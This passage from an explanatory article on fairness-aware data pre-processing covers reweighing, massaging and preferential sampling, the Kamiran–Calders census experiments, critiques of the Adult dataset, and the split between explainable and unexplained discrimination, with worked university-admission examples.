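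| Job | + labels | − labels | Weight of + | Weight of − | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (women) | 23 | 37 | 30.7 | 31.7 | Rejects all |
| Cook (women) | 7 | 33 | 9.3 | 28.3 | Rejects all |
| Engineer (men) | 24 | 6 | 19.2 | 7.2 | Accepts all |
| Driver (men) | 26 | 44 | 20.8 | 52.8 | Rejects all |

Massaging moved the score of the predictions from +30 points to −30. Reweighing leaves it at +30, because the weighted share of would-be teachers who were successful is just under half. If 24 teachers and 6 cooks had been successful, instead of 23 and 7, the weights would be the same but that share would be just over half. The model would then accept all 60 would-be teachers, and the score would be −30.

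### Reweighing in today's software

Reweighing takes only a few lines of code, and most fairness toolkits include it. AIF360, an open-source library that IBM started, calculates the four weights from the counts in each cell. The user has to specify which group is "privileged", but the choice doesn't affect the weights, because the formula treats both groups alike. If the records already have weights, as survey records often do, AIF360 multiplies them by the new ones. It can also handle several sensitive attributes at once by creating a cell for every combination, which makes small and empty cells more likely.

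The main practical difficulty is passing the weights to the learning algorithm. In scikit-learn, a preprocessing step normally returns only the altered records, so a step that also returns weights doesn't fit the usual pipeline. AIF360 works around this with a wrapper that handles both reweighing and training. scikit-fair and Lale, another Python library, have similar wrappers. In Orange, a program for analysing data without writing code, reweighing is a component that adds a column of weights to the table.

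Users also have to decide whether to apply weights when they test a model. If the test data includes weights, H2O uses them to calculate accuracy, so anyone who wants to test on unmodified data, as Kamiran and Calders did, should leave the weights out.

Researchers still use reweighing as a baseline for newer methods. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compared it with two other pre-processing methods on synthetic data. The data was generated with added noise to protect the privacy of the people in the original records. Of the three methods, reweighing gave the most stable and predictable improvements in fairness.

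The proof that reweighing removes discrimination covers only the weighted training data, not the predictions of a model trained on it. Documentation sometimes overstates the result, as when Holistic AI's *Reweighing* guide says the weights ensure that the trained model is free from discrimination.

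## Early tests on census data and the cost in accuracy (2009–2012)

Only experiments can show whether a model trained on corrected data discriminates less. Most of the early evidence comes from a 2012 paper by Kamiran and Calders, which combined their earlier work and tested all their methods side by side.

### The set-up

The tests used three main datasets. The first was the US census income data, known as Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The second was the 2001 Dutch census, cut to 60,420 records and used to predict whether a person had a prestigious occupation, again with sex as the sensitive attribute. The third covered 1,994 American communities and was used to predict whether a community had a high rate of violent crime. Its sensitive attribute was whether the Black share of the community's population exceeded a threshold.

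Kamiran and Calders prepared the training data in five ways: massaging with a naive Bayes ranker, massaging with a nearest-neighbour ranker, reweighing, uniform sampling and preferential sampling. They combined each with five learning algorithms: naive Bayes, a decision tree, and nearest-neighbour classifiers that predict the most common label among the 1, 3 or 7 most similar records. They compared these 25 combinations with models trained on unaltered data and models trained after deleting the sensitive attribute and the attributes most correlated with it.

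They tested each combination with 10-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts, trains a model on nine and tests it on the tenth, then repeats until every part has been the test set once. They altered only the nine training parts, so accuracy measures how well the models matched the original labels.

### Deleting the sensitive attribute

Kamiran and Calders first checked how much deletion alone would achieve. They trained decision trees with and without the sensitive attribute and measured the discrimination score of the predictions, in percentage points. This table includes the German loan data, which they had used in 2009:

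| Dataset | With the sensitive attribute | Without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US census income | 16.48 | 16.65 | +0.17 |
| German loans | 11.09 | 9.32 | −1.77 |
| US communities | 40.14 | 38.07 | −2.07 |
| Dutch census | 34.91 | 17.92 | −16.99 |

Deleting the sex column from the census income data slightly raised the discrimination score, probably because another column records family relationships with values such as "husband" and "wife", which reveal the sex of most married people. Deletion worked much better on the Dutch census, where it removed about half of the discrimination but left 18 points.

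### What the corrected data achieved

On the census income data, preferential sampling with a decision tree reduced discrimination from 16.48 points to 3.32, while accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. With a seven-nearest-neighbour classifier, preferential sampling reduced discrimination from 17.93 points to 0.11. Massaging and preferential sampling gave the best combinations of low discrimination and high accuracy. Reweighing and uniform sampling did somewhat worse, although reweighing kept accuracy high. Discrimination also fell substantially on the other two datasets, with little loss of accuracy.

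About 76% of the people in the census data have a low income, so a rule that predicts a low income for everybody is right about 76% of the time and has a discrimination score of zero. The decision tree was only about 10 points more accurate than this rule. Preferential sampling lowered the tree's accuracy by 1.75 points, more than a sixth of that advantage.

Some combinations scored below zero, which means they favoured women. Kamiran and Calders did not count this as a fault. They defined one model as better than another if it was at least as accurate, its score was no higher, and it improved on at least one of the two. At equal accuracy, a score of −5 is therefore better than a score of 0. They acknowledged that this may seem counter-intuitive, and pointed out that pushing the score below zero reduces accuracy further. The experiments did not measure whether men now did worse than comparable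 women, which Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders examined in 2011.

### Why the choice of learner matters

Kamiran and Calders also tested how massaging depends on a learner's sensitivity to noise (errors in individual records). They used nearest-neighbour classifiers, which become less sensitive as the number of neighbours grows. Suppose massaging changes one rejected woman's label to +. A classifier that copies the label of the single most similar record will accept every new applicant whose closest match is her record. A classifier that takes a majority vote of the 19 most similar records will accept those applicants only if at least nine of the other 18 records are also labelled +. As the number of neighbours rose from 1 to 19, both discrimination and accuracy tended to rise. A massaged label disagrees with the labels around it, just as a recording error does, and averaging over many neighbours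 reduces the influence of both.

A later test found even larger differences between learners. Vegter (2021), in *On the sensitivity of fair classification to deviations in data distributions*, a master's thesis, used records of 30,000 credit card holders in Taiwan to predict who would default. Women defaulted less often, so they were the favoured group. The table gives the share of the gap between the sexes that each method removed from the predictions:

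| Learner | Reweighing | Massaging |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 55% | 65% |
| Decision tree | 25% | 84% |
| XGBoost (trees built in sequence) | 33% | 70% |
| Random forest (an average of many trees) | 4% | 40% |

The massaging column fits the noise explanation, since a single tree responded most and an average of many trees least. The reweighing column fits it less well, because logistic regression is fairly stable yet responded far more than the single tree. The gaps were only about three points to begin with, so the percentages are based on small differences. Still, someone who reweighs the data and then trains a random forest may have changed almost nothing.

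Vegter also tested the models on data with a different amount of bias from the training data. When the test set contained extra men who had repaid, so that men defaulted less often than women, massaging overcorrected with all four learners and the predictions favoured men. The size of the correction depends on the training data and stays fixed after training.

### The least that parity can cost

Kamiran and Calders also proved how much accuracy a model must lose to reduce discrimination. They began with a perfect classifier, which reproduces every label in the data and so has the same discrimination score as the data. Any change to its predictions is an error, so losing the least accuracy means making the fewest changes that achieve the desired reduction in discrimination.

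Let d and f again be the sizes of the deprived and favoured groups, and N the number of all records. Changing one prediction in a group of n people moves that group's rate by 1/n, so changes go furthest in the smaller group. If the total number of favourable decisions is free to vary, the cheapest method is to change predictions only there, and the loss is:

loss of accuracy = min(d, f)/N × reduction in discrimination

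If the total must stay the same, every extra acceptance in the deprived group requires a rejection in the favoured group. The number of pairs is then the same as in massaging, and each pair causes two errors:

loss of accuracy = 2 × d/N × f/N × reduction in discrimination

The census data has a discrimination score of 19.45 points. A classifier with a score of zero can be at most 93.6% accurate on this data if the number of favourable decisions can vary, and at most 91.4% accurate if it is fixed.

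Real models are less accurate than that, so these ceilings don't show how much accuracy they will lose by reaching parity. A second theorem covers an imperfect model whose predictions are changed at random within each group. If the model is right with probability a, each change loses a correct answer with probability a and gains one with probability 1 − a, for an average loss of 2a − 1. Both formulas are therefore multiplied by 2a − 1, which is 0.72 for the decision tree's accuracy of 86.05%. Random changes that lowered the tree's discrimination score from 16.48 to 3.32 would have lowered its accuracy by about 3.1 points, or 4.2 if the total number of positive predictions were fixed. Preferential sampling achieved the same reduction in discrimination with a loss of only 1.75 points.

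### Why borderline cases are cheaper

Most models give scores as well as decisions, so it is possible to do better than choosing at random which decisions to change. If the scores are accurate probabilities, a person with a score of 0.52 has a 52% chance of deserving a +. Rejecting that person instead of accepting them reduces the expected number of correct predictions by 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04. Rejecting somebody with a score of 0.98 reduces it by 0.96. The first reductions in discrimination therefore lower accuracy very little, but later ones lower it more as the borderline cases run out.

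Kamiran and Calders confirmed this on the census data by setting separate thresholds for women and men. They rejected such thresholds for real decisions but treated the results as a target for their own methods.

### Accuracy against biased labels

All these losses are measured against the recorded labels, which may be biased. For this reason, Favier, Calders and colleagues call the trade-off between fairness and accuracy false in *How to be fair?* (2024). They cite experiments by Wick and colleagues, who created synthetic data in which both groups had the same rate of favourable labels, then added bias to it. Some models trained on the biased data with a fairness correction were more accurate on the original, unbiased data than models trained without one.

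*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves that a form of reweighing can recover the right decisions under certain conditions. This method gives extra weight only to the deprived group's favourable labels, until their weighted share equals the favoured group's. Suppose an employer has 100 women with strong CVs, 90 of whom are suitable, and 100 with weak CVs, 10 of whom are suitable. The numbers for men are the same. The employer labels every man correctly but gives half of the suitable women a negative label.

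| Women | Suitable | Recorded + | Recorded − | Weight of + after tripling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong CV | 90 | 45 | 55 | 135 |
| Weak CV | 10 | 5 | 95 | 15 |

A model that follows the majority of the recorded labels rejects all the women. Half of the men have a favourable label, so the women's 50 favourable labels must be given triple weight to equal their 150 unfavourable ones. The model then accepts the women with strong CVs and rejects the rest, which is the best it can do with this information. Accepting the women with strong CVs matches their recorded labels in only 45% of cases, compared with 55% for rejecting them, but it matches their actual suitability in 90%.

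The example works because women and men are equally suitable and the employer's errors are unrelated to the women's CVs. Favier and colleagues warn that equalizing the rates is not enough in general. A correction that changes the wrong people's labels can make the data less accurate. The defence is also weak for the census data, because its labels record facts about income.

### Later benchmarks

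*On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification* (Žliobaitė, 2015) repeated the massaging test on the census income data. With a decision tree that did not use sex as an input, massaging cut discrimination from 17.9 to 6.1 points and accuracy from 85.0% to 83.5%. These results were similar to those from 2012.

The same experiments showed that comparing raw discrimination scores can mislead when acceptance rates differ. A model that accepts nobody has a score of zero, and one that accepts very few people can't have a large score. Without massaging, a naive Bayes model that ignored sex had a score of 10.9 points, against 19.9 in the data. But it predicted a high income for only 14.4% of people, when 24.7% had one. Žliobaitė therefore divides the score by the highest value possible at the same acceptance rate, which would occur if every man were accepted before any woman.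 On this scale the model scored 51% and the data 54%, so most of the apparent improvement came from accepting fewer people. Massaging did lower the adjusted score, but at some acceptance rates it pushed the score below zero, which is reverse discrimination by this measure.

*Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* introduced FairPrep, a framework for testing pre-processing methods under the same conditions. Reweighing eliminated the gap between the groups' rates of favourable labels in the training data, as its formula guarantees. The gap had been 19.5 percentage points in Adult, 13.5 in COMPAS (criminal records used to predict reoffending) and 7.5 in German Credit. Before reweighing, women in Adult had favourable labels at 36% of the men's rate.

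The test of predictions is more informative, although the published results cover only logistic regression on Adult. FairPrep tried every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99. After reweighing, most measures of unfairness stayed closer to zero across that range, although the differences between the groups' error rates fluctuated somewhat. Balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on positive cases and its accuracy on negative cases, was about the same as before. Some people may still have been worse off, since Ionescu and colleagues found that overall accuracy can stay the same while errors move from one group to another. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) similarly reports that, on four standard datasets including Adult, existing fairness methods shifted unfairness from one measure to another instead of reducing all of them.

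### What is wrong with Adult

Many of these results depend on the Adult dataset. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues traced it to a 1994 US survey and counted more than 300 fairness papers that had used it. The earliest they knew of was the 2009 paper in which Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy proposed reweighing.

One criticism of the census data concerns its income threshold of $50,000. The median income in 1994 was $26,000, and 89% of women earned less than $50,000. A model can therefore be right about most women by predicting a low income for all of them. Logistic regression was 92.7% accurate for women and 85% overall, whereas models in other fields often do worse for disadvantaged groups.

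To test how much the threshold matters, Ding and colleagues rebuilt the dataset with people's actual incomes and varied the threshold from $6,000 to $70,000. They tested three fairness methods, though not massaging or reweighing. Achieving demographic parity reduced accuracy much more with a threshold near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. The modest losses that Kamiran and Calders reported may therefore be partly due to an unusual threshold.

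Ding and colleagues also published larger replacement datasets from newer surveys, covering income, employment, health insurance, housing and commuting. On these datasets, the effect of the same fairness method varied greatly between US states, so a result from one dataset may not hold elsewhere. Researchers have been slow to give up Adult. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found it in 48 studies, more than any other dataset. *Where to Intervene?* still used it in 2026, alongside one of the replacements, with the income threshold set at the median of $38,000.

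## How equal acceptance rates can disadvantage the favoured group (2011)

In 2011 Žliobaitė and colleagues, including the inventors of massaging, argued that their earlier methods overcorrected, because part of the gap in acceptance rates between two groups may have a legitimate explanation.

The 2011 paper opens with the example of the Adult data, in which men work more hours on average than women. If a correction for discrimination gave both sexes the same average salary, men would earn about 14% less per hour than women.

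The paper also lists average annual incomes of $10,900 for women and $30,400 for men, which must be a mistake. The dataset records only whether people earn more than $50,000, and the figures match the percentages of women and men who do.

The same argument applies to percentages. If longer hours raise the chance of a high income, equalizing that chance between the sexes leaves a man with a lower chance than a woman who works the same hours. But hours probably explain only part of the gap, since men's working week is 16% longer than women's, while men are almost three times as likely to have a high income.

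### A model of biased decisions

Separating the legitimate part of a gap from the rest requires some account of how the rest arises. Žliobaitė and colleagues use their model, in which men get a fixed bonus and women an equal penalty. If b is the bonus and θ is the acceptance threshold, a man needs a qualification score above θ − b and a woman above θ + b. In their simulations, every test score from 1 to 100 is equally common, θ is 70 and b is 5. Without bias, 30% of each sex would get in. With bias, men need more than 65 and women more than 75, so 35% of men and 25% of women get in.

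This bias is only one reason acceptance rates might differ. The qualification score can depend on attributes that are more common in one group, such as long working hours, and then the rates differ even if b is zero. Massaging and reweighing treat the whole gap as the effect of b. Žliobaitė and colleagues want to remove the effect of b but keep the effect of the qualifications.

### Gaps without unequal treatment

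A well-known case of a misleading gap comes from the University of California, Berkeley. For autumn 1973 its graduate departments admitted 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants. DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions* breaks down the figures for six majors. The table gives each major's share of the men's and women's applications to the six, followed by the admission rates:

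| Major | Share of men's applications | Share of women's applications | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31% | 6% | 62% | 82% |
| B | 21% | 1% | 63% | 68% |
| C | 12% | 32% | 37% | 34% |
| D | 15% | 20% | 33% | 35% |
| E | 7% | 21% | 28% | 24% |
| F | 14% | 19% | 6% | 7% |

Women were admitted at a higher rate than men in four of the six majors. Their overall rate was lower because half of the men, but only 7% of the women, applied to the two majors that admitted most of their applicants. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* calculates that if both sexes had spread their applications across the six majors in the same way, the overall admission rates would have been 39% for men and 43% for women.

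Žliobaitė and colleagues conclude that Berkeley did not discriminate. This follows only if the choice of department is a legitimate reason for different outcomes. They call such an attribute explanatory.

They then construct a cleaner example, in which 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply to a university with two programmes. Each programme accepts women and men at exactly the same rate:

| | Medicine | Computer science | Both programmes |
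|---|---|---|---|
| Women accepted | 160 of 800 (20%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 240 of 1,000 (24%) |
| Men accepted | 40 of 200 (20%) | 320 of 800 (40%) | 360 of 1,000 (36%) |

Nobody's sex affected the decision, but the discrimination score is 12 points because more women applied to the programme that is harder to get into.

### Applying the global methods to the fair university

Žliobaitė and colleagues call massaging and preferential sampling global when a user applies them to the whole dataset at once. Reweighing is global in the same sense. The paper does not show how these methods would affect the fair university, so the figures below are newly calculated from the formulas in the earlier sections.

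Reweighing divides the overall acceptance rate of 30% by each group's own acceptance rate, and does the same with the rejection rates. Accepted women get a weight of 0.30/0.24 = 1.25 and rejected women 0.70/0.76 = 0.92. Accepted men get 0.30/0.36 = 0.83 and rejected men 0.70/0.64 = 1.09. In medicine, the 160 accepted women now count as 200 and the 640 rejected women as about 589, so the women's weighted acceptance rate is 200/789, or 25.3%. The 40 accepted men count as 33 and the 160 rejected men as 175, so the men's rate is 16.0%.

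Massaging requires M = 0.12 × 1,000 × 1,000/2,000 = 60 pairs of label changes. Suppose the ranker uses only the programme each person applied to. It gives every computer science applicant a score of 40% and every medicine applicant a score of 20%. The highest-scoring rejected women all applied to computer science, so all 60 promotions are in that programme. The lowest-scoring accepted men are the 40 in medicine. All of them lose their places, as do 20 men in computer science.

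Preferential sampling with the same ranker deletes those 120 people's records. It replaces them with copies of 60 accepted women in medicine and 60 rejected men in computer science. The acceptance rates in the corrected training data are:

| Method | Women, medicine | Men, medicine | Women, computer science | Men, computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Reweighing | 25.3% | 16.0% | 47.5% | 33.7% |
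| Massaging | 20% | 0% | 70% | 37.5% |
| Preferential sampling | 25.6% | 0% | 57.1% | 35.7% |

All three methods bring the discrimination score to zero but introduce unequal treatment into data that had none. A better ranker would make massaging less extreme, but not fair. The least disruptive choice would be to promote women only in medicine and demote men only in computer science, where the groups are largest. Even then, women would be 7.5 points ahead in both programmes.

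How much of this reaches the final model depends on the model's inputs. If they include attributes that reveal sex, the model can learn a separate acceptance rate for each sex. If the only input is the programme, it learns one rate per programme, which applies to men and women alike. After reweighing, those rates are 23.4% for medicine and 36.6% for computer science, and the discrimination score of the model's predictions is 7.9 points. After massaging, they are 16% and 44%, and the score is 16.8 points. In this case, massaging increases the gap it was supposed to close, because it moves acceptances from medicine, where most applicants are women, to computer science, where most are men.

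### Splitting the discrimination score

Real data may contain both a legitimate gap and a biased one. In the second example by Žliobaitė and colleagues, the same people apply to the same programmes, but the university now favours men:

| | Medicine | Computer science | Both programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women accepted | 120 of 800 (15%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 190 of 1,000 (19%) |
| Men accepted | 50 of 200 (25%) | 360 of 800 (45%) | 410 of 1,000 (41%) |

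The discrimination score is 41 − 19 = 22 points. The first step in splitting it is to estimate the rate at which each programme would have accepted applicants if it had treated men and women equally. Žliobaitė and colleagues use the average of the men's and women's rates, which is (15% + 25%)/2 = 20% for medicine and (35% + 45%)/2 = 40% for computer science.

Applying these fair rates to the actual applications gives men an overall rate of 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 40% = 36%, and women 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 24%. The difference of 12 points is the explainable part of the score, since it would exist even without bias. The remaining 22 − 12 = 10 points are the unexplained part, which the paper calls "bad discrimination".

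In general, let e stand for a value of the explanatory attribute, here a programme. Let P(e | favoured) be the share of the favoured group with that value, and let P*(+ | e) be the fair rate. Then:

explainable = Σ [P(e | favoured) − P(e | deprived)] × P*(+ | e)

unexplained = disc − explainable

The symbol Σ means adding up the results for all values of e. An attribute can explain part of the gap only if it is related to both the sensitive attribute and the outcome. If it has no relation to the sensitive attribute, the difference in brackets is zero for every value, which is why race explains almost none of the gap between men and women in the census data. If it has no relation to the outcome, P*(+ | e) is the same for every value and the terms cancel out.

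Substituting the average rates and rearranging gives a more intuitive version:

unexplained = Σ ½[P(e | favoured) + P(e | deprived)] × [P(+ | e, favoured) − P(+ | e, deprived)]

This is a weighted average of the gaps within the programmes. Men are 10 points ahead in both, so the unexplained part is 10 points. A negative result means reverse discrimination. In the fair university, the unexplained part was zero before any correction, −11.6 points after reweighing and about −26 points after massaging.

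In the first section's university example, men were 15 points behind women in both programmes. The score of zero there is the sum of an explainable +15 and an unexplained −15.

The two parts can have opposite signs while the overall score has the wrong sign. Suppose the university in the second example keeps its biased acceptance rates, but 800 men and 200 women apply to medicine and the rest to computer science. A woman's chance is still 10 percentage points lower than a man's in either programme, but 31% of women and 29% of men get in overall, so women seem to have a small advantage. The score of −2 is the sum of −12 and +10. Žliobaitė and colleagues note that this is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Massaging would treat the men as the deprived group and promote ten of them, which would make the discrimination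 against women worse.

### Why the fair rate is an average

A simpler estimate of a programme's fair rate is the share of all its applicants who got in. In the second example, medicine accepted 170 of 1,000 applicants (17%) and computer science 430 of 1,000 (43%). With these pooled rates, the explainable part is 0.6 × (43 − 17) = 15.6 points, which leaves 6.4 points unexplained instead of 10.

Žliobaitė and colleagues reject the pooled rates because the bias has already distorted them. Medicine's rate is low partly because most of its applicants are women, whom the university penalized. Using 17% as the fair rate would make medicine look more selective than it is, and a model trained to match that rate would reject too many of its applicants. The model would then discriminate by programme instead of sex, which is a form of redlining.

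Averaging avoids this by giving the two sexes equal weight, however many of each applied. Under the model of bias, the bonus raises men's acceptance rate by about as much as the penalty lowers women's, so the two effects cancel out in the average. In both the simulations and the university examples, applicants to medicine lose 10 points, applicants to computer science gain 10, and the bias is 5 points in either direction. This gives exactly the rates of the second example, 15% and 25% in medicine and 35% and 45% in computer science. The averages, 20% and 40%, match the rates with the bias removed.

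They are exactly correct only because every test score is equally common. Suppose instead that scores follow a bell curve and the threshold is one standard deviation above the mean, so that 15.9% of people would get in without bias. If men get a bonus of half a standard deviation and women get an equal penalty, 30.9% of men and 6.7% of women get in, and the average is 18.8%. This average is too high because more people score just below the threshold than just above it, so the bonus lets in more men than the number of women the penalty keeps out.

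The choice of reference rate can matter much more when bias varies between programmes. Suppose medicine accepts 20% of both sexes, while computer science accepts 50% of men and 30% of women. With the same applicants as before, the overall score is again 22 points. If the men's rates are fair, 4 points are unexplained. If the women's rates are fair, 16 points are. Using the average of the two sexes' rates gives 10. The 4 points are how much women's overall acceptance rate would have risen if the university had treated them like men, and the 16 points are how much men's would have fallen if it had treated them like women.

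Averaging also assumes that the number of places can change. In the second example, it would give medicine 200 students instead of 170, and computer science 400 instead of 430. Žliobaitė and colleagues consider this reasonable for loans and salaries, where cases arrive one at a time and everyone who qualifies can get a favourable decision. They concede that a fixed number may make more sense for scholarships, jobs and university places, where the decision-maker ranks a batch of applicants after a deadline. Their example concerns university places, so the pooled rates may be right for it. If medicine has exactly 170 places, an unbiased committee would accept 17% of each sex, and the unexplained part would be 6.4 points.

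### What counts as an explanation

The result depends even more on whether the explanatory attribute is acceptable. If choice of programme is a legitimate reason for different outcomes, 10 of the 22 points in the second example are unexplained; otherwise, all 22 are.

An attribute can meet both of the formula's conditions without justifying a difference between groups, so statistics cannot settle which explanations are acceptable. In the census data, the relationship column accounts for much of the income gap between men and women, largely because it records who is a husband and who is a wife. Žliobaitė and colleagues doubt that it is a good explanation, but consider age and working hours perfectly valid reasons for different incomes.

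Even working hours are open to dispute as an explanation for different rates. CDEI, the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, used the Adult data in an example where a company wants to advertise a premium credit card to high earners. It treated hours as a "legitimate risk factor", so the company could target men and women at different rates if they worked different hours. But it warned that women's shorter hours could reflect systemic bias, such as pressure to stay at home and raise children. A correction that accepts hours as an explanation would leave the effect of that pressure in place.

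The objection applies to both parts of the explainable difference. Differences in what people apply for or how long they work may result from earlier discrimination. The differences in acceptance rates or pay between those choices may also be discriminatory. A university might have made medicine harder to get into because so many women apply, or an employer might pay less for the jobs that women usually do. The formula would count the whole effect as explainable, since men who make the same choice get the same treatment. Žliobaitė and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that the unexplained discrimination in the historical data came from direct use of the sensitive attribute, with no redlining. A user would have trouble checking this assumption, because a programme with strict standards and a programme with discriminatory standards can produce the same table of acceptances.

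*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* argues more generally that no criterion based only on observed data can resolve questions of fairness conclusively, because such criteria ignore how the data came about. The split is a criterion of this kind. In *Causal Modeling-Based Discrimination Discovery and Removal*, Zhang, Wu and Wu similarly criticize existing methods for failing to separate the influence of discrimination from influences that are merely correlated with it. They propose drawing a causal graph, in which arrows show what affects what, and measuring the effect of the sensitive attribute along particular paths. One path might lead straight from sex to the decision, and another through choice of programme. This makes the assumptions explicit, but somebody still has to decide whether the second path is acceptable.

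Žliobaitė and colleagues leave this decision to the law or to experts because they see "no objective truth" about which attribute is the more reasonable explanation. *Explainable and Non-explainable Discrimination in Classification* (Kamiran and Žliobaitė, 2013) takes the same position. Its example is a recruiter who hires more men because more men have higher education. The law or experts could accept that difference in education as an explanation.

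The law sometimes determines whether an attribute can justify a difference between groups. Žliobaitė and colleagues cite a lawsuit against a large consultancy that rejected job applicants with criminal records, which correlated with race. By their account, the court found the practice discriminatory because a conviction was not relevant at that stage of recruitment. The answer can also depend on what the attribute is used for. Age may reasonably explain a difference in income, but Kamiran and Calders note that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits lenders from discriminating by age or marital status.

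Where the law doesn't say which differences between the groups are legitimate, leaving the choice to experts shifts the disagreement without resolving it. Demographic parity also makes this choice, because equalizing the overall acceptance rates treats every difference between the groups as illegitimate, including a difference in the programmes they applied to.

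## Local methods that remove only unexplained differences (2011 onwards)

Žliobaitė and colleagues proposed two methods, local massaging and local preferential sampling, that correct the unexplained part of the discrimination score and leave the explainable part alone. The methods are local because they split the training data by the explanatory attribute and correct each subset separately. In the university examples, one subset contains the applicants to medicine and the other contains the applicants to computer science.

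After correcting each part of the data, Žliobaitė and colleagues put the parts back together and train a single model on all of them. They decided against training a separate model on each part because each model would have fewer records to learn from, and the labels would still need correcting.

### Local massaging

The method has six steps:

1. Split the training data into parts, one for each value of the explanatory attribute.
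2. In each part, set a target rate, which is the average of the two groups' rates of favourable labels.
3. Train a separate ranker on each part and score its records.
4. For each group in each part, multiply the number of people by the distance between the group's rate and the target. This is the number of labels to change.
5. In the group above the target, change that many + labels to −, starting with the lowest scores. In the group below the target, change that many − labels to +, starting with the highest scores.
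6. Recombine the parts and train the final model.

In the second university example, where men are 10 percentage points ahead in both programmes, the changes are:

| Applicants | Number | Accepted before | Target rate | Accepted after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, medicine | 800 | 120 (15%) | 20% | 160 | +40 |
| Men, medicine | 200 | 50 (25%) | 20% | 40 | −10 |
| Women, computer science | 200 | 70 (35%) | 40% | 80 | +10 |
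| Men, computer science | 800 | 360 (45%) | 40% | 320 | −40 |

Local massaging gives 50 women a favourable label and removes it from 50 men, whereas global massaging would change 110 labels in each direction. After local massaging, 24% of women and 36% of men have a favourable label, and the remaining gap of 12 percentage points is entirely explainable.

In the first example, where the university treats everyone fairly, each group is already at its programme's target, so local massaging changes no labels. Global massaging changed 120 labels in the same example.

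The difference between the two methods is reversed when the overall rates are equal but men are 15 points behind women in each programme. Global massaging changes nothing because there is no overall gap. Local massaging promotes 75 men and demotes 75 women, which leaves men at 37.5% and women at 22.5%. The discrimination score rises from 0 to 15 points, while the unexplained part goes from −15 to 0. Anyone implementing the method has to allow for such cases, because the published pseudocode always promotes women and demotes men.

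The method needs target acceptance rates as well as equal treatment within each programme. *Explainable and Non-explainable Discrimination in Classification* describes a hypothetical admissions committee that can't see applicants' sex but knows that most women apply to medicine. If it cut medicine's acceptance rate to 10% and raised computer science's to 50%, it would still accept 600 people and treat men and women in each programme alike, but it would accept only 18% of women, compared with 42% of men. Fixing the target rates in advance prevents the correction from introducing this kind of redlining.

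Unlike global massaging, local massaging can change the total number of favourable labels. The total stays at 600 in the second example only because the two programmes mirror each other. In the full census data, men outnumber women two to one, so moving both sexes to the average of their rates takes more favourable labels from men than it gives to women. If an explanatory attribute explained none of the gap, local massaging would promote about 1,575 women and demote about 3,175 men, leaving the data with 1,600 fewer high earners, a loss of about one in seven.

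### Local preferential sampling

Local preferential sampling uses the same parts, targets and rankers, but deletes and duplicates records instead of changing labels. Among the women who applied to medicine, it deletes the 40 highest-scoring rejected applicants and duplicates the 40 lowest-scoring accepted ones. Among the men, it deletes the 10 lowest-scoring accepted applicants and duplicates the 10 highest-scoring rejected ones. Including the corresponding changes in computer science, it makes 100 deletions and 100 duplications, and every group keeps its original size.

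The published pseudocode gives half these numbers, which must be a mistake. Twenty deletions and 20 duplications would raise women's rate in medicine only from 15% to 17.5%, and the matching changes would lower men's only to 22.5%, so half of the gap would remain. Žliobaitė and colleagues probably ran their experiments with the right numbers, since the method removed nearly all the unexplained difference in one of their two datasets.

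### The 2011 experiments

The experiments used a sample of 15,696 records from Adult and 60,420 records from the 2001 Dutch census, with sex as the sensitive attribute in both. Žliobaitė and colleagues trained decision trees and tested them with 10-fold cross-validation. They repeated the tests with each of the other attributes (12 in Adult and 10 in the Dutch data) as the explanatory one, whether or not it was a plausible justification.

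Deleting the sex column left unexplained discrimination, especially in the Adult data. Global massaging and global preferential sampling removed the overall gap in the Adult data, but they overcorrected and caused reverse discrimination when several of the attributes were used as the explanatory one. The reverse discrimination was largest for marital status and relationship, and smaller for age and weekly hours. In the Dutch data, both methods overcorrected when education level was the explanatory attribute.

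The local methods reduced the unexplained difference in Adult to nearly zero without reversing it, except when local massaging used relationship as the explanatory attribute. Accuracy on the original labels fell by at most 5%. *Explainable and Non-explainable Discrimination in Classification* reports that the local methods were more accurate than the global ones, as expected, since local methods usually have less to correct.

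How far the global methods overshot depends on whether marital status can justify a difference in income. *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016) estimated the effect of sex on income in the Adult dataset along separate causal paths. Only 2.5 points came directly from sex, while 17.5 points came through marital status. Most of the gap therefore needs correcting if one regards marital status as a stand-in for sex, but almost none of it does if one accepts marital status as an explanation.

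In the Dutch data, the same analysis found 22 points of direct effect and only 0.1 through marital status. The local methods did less well on this dataset, leaving some unexplained difference. Žliobaitė and colleagues attributed this to the weak correlation between sex and the other attributes, since they designed the methods for strong correlations that cause redlining. Weak correlations don't explain why a model trained on corrected labels should still discriminate, though they do make the methods less necessary, because deleting the sex column then removes more of the discrimination.

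Žliobaitė and colleagues also tried a simpler approach, which trains separate rankers for men and women and uses them directly to accept the target share of each sex. The results were worse, which they attribute to the decision tree not producing smooth scores. A tree gives the same score to everyone in the same branch, so it can't always separate applicants near a threshold.

### Several explanatory attributes and small groups

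A fair comparison of incomes may need to account for both working hours and experience. Making a part for every combination of values does this, but the parts become very small as attributes are added. Three attributes with ten values each give 1,000 combinations, or about 16 people per combination in the Adult sample. In the extreme case each part contains one person, and the method finds no discrimination because there is nobody to compare that person with.

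Small parts also make chance differences look like discrimination. Suppose a part contains ten women and ten men, and everyone has a 30% chance of a favourable label. The rates for women and men will still differ by at least 20 percentage points in 46% of such parts. Local massaging would correct all of these differences, even though they arose by chance.

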